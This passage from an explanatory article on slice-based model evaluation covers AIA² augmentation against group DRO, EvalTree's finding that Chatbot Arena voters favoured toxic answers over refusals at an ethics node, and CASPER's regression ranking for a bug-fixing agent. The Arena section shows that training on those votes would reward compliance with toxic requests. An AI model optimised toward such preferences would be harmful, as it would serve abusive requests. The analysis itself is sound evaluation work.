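| posts about disasters | 69.5 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| business reviews | 78.4 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| hate speech | 54.3 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| security documents | 59.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| texts from five specialist fields | 60.9 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 63.8 |

*Focal loss* gives more weight to cases the model predicts poorly, whatever group they belong to. Group DRO beat it by 0.6 to 2.0 points on four datasets but scored 1.7 points lower on the reviews. That is a modest gain for a method that needs a group label on every training case. GEORGE, which finds its own clusters and trains for the worst of them, did better than group DRO on two of the three classification tasks.

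The fourth column shows AIA²'s results when it duplicated the chosen texts instead of rewriting them. Rewriting did better on four of the five datasets, by 1.0 to 2.3 points. This suggests that a slice often needs more variety, which reweighting the existing texts can't supply. Because AIA² creates targeted data, its lead over group DRO is a reason not to give up on adding data too soon, although that lead is half a point or less on disaster posts and security documents.

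Rao and colleagues also replaced AIA²'s groups with random ones, and the worst group's score fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points. But a random group has roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, so that version may have found few shortages and written fewer new texts. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of finding the right slices.

AIA² could also make the problem of wrong labels worse. It starts from the texts with the highest loss, and mislabelled texts tend to be among them. Its filter checks whether the model's prediction for a rewrite resembles its prediction for the original, which doesn't show whether the original label was right. An engineer should check a sample of labels before using AIA² or group DRO.

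### When the test is at fault

A model can also look weak on a slice because the test rewards the wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they used EvalTree on votes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena. They built a capability tree from the users' requests and ranked 64 models at every node. At a node about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models.

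Many of the requests at that node were toxic. An automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of them, compared with 4.7% of requests on the whole leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues then looked at pairs of answers in which the tool flagged one answer as toxic and not the other. The answer without toxic content was often a refusal:

| Requests | Voters preferred the toxic answer | Voters preferred the toxic answer or called it a tie |
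|---|---|---|
| whole leaderboard | 50.9% | 72.0% |
| this node | 86.8% | 97.4% |

The node's percentages match 33 and 37 out of 38, so there may have been only 38 such pairs. Even so, 33 out of 38 would be very unlikely if voters had no preference. The moderation tool misses some toxic text, and most of the node's requests weren't flagged, so these votes may not explain the whole ranking.

If GPT-4's developers had treated this node as a weakness and trained the model on answers that voters liked, they would have taught it to comply with toxic requests. A better repair is to put those requests in a separate slice and grade the answers by whether the model should have complied.

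Slicing can expose faults in a test as well as in a model. A surprising result, such as a weak model beating a strong one, is a good reason to read the cases before repairing anything.

### Checking that the repair broke nothing else

Any of these repairs can make the model worse on other slices. Software engineers call a loss of this kind a *regression*, and they rerun old tests after every change to look for one. Muse and colleagues studied this with an agent that fixes bugs in software. They used 500 bug reports from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified and divided them into 52 or 60 slices. They then compared the agent's results before and after four changes:

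| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| from Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| first change to the prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| second change to the prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall score rose after three of the changes, but some slices got worse every time. The first change to the prompt mostly reworded the instructions for submitting a finished repair, yet more than half the slices got worse.

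Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The slices held only eight to ten bugs on average, and a single extra failure was enough for a slice to count as worse. CASPER, the program that made the slices, groups bugs partly by whether the old version fixed them. In a slice where the old version fixed every bug, the new one can only do the same or worse. Suppose such a slice has eight bugs and the agent has a 95% chance of fixing each one. Even if the agent hasn't changed, it will fail on at least one of them in 34% of reruns. An engineer can measure this effect by running the old version twice and counting how many slices seem to get worse.

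Rerunning an agent on every case is slow and expensive, so CASPER also predicts which slices a change has damaged. It first learns from the old version's logs which behaviours tend to go with failure, such as how much of its time the agent spends testing and whether it edits the same files as the accepted repair. It then runs the new version on one to four bugs from each slice and ranks the slices by whether failures have increased and how far the agent's behaviour has shifted.

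Muse and colleagues measured how quickly someone working down the ranking would find the slices that had got worse. CASPER scored 8% to 34% higher than a random order with one bug sampled per slice, and 37% to 46% higher with four. But four bugs from each of 52 slices is 208 bugs, or 42% of a full rerun, and beating a random order after that much testing isn't very impressive. It would be fairer to compare CASPER with a ranking based simply on how many of the sampled bugs the old version had fixed and the new one hadn't.

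The results also somewhat overstate how well CASPER works, because Muse and colleagues tried 12 versions of the ranking and reported the best one for each change. They tested it on sets where half the slices had got worse, a larger share than in three of the four original sets. CASPER may still be useful when a full rerun is too expensive, but a low place in its ranking doesn't show that a slice is safe. After every change, engineers should retest the slices where mistakes are dangerous, wherever CASPER ranks them, and they should rerun the full set before a release if they can afford it.
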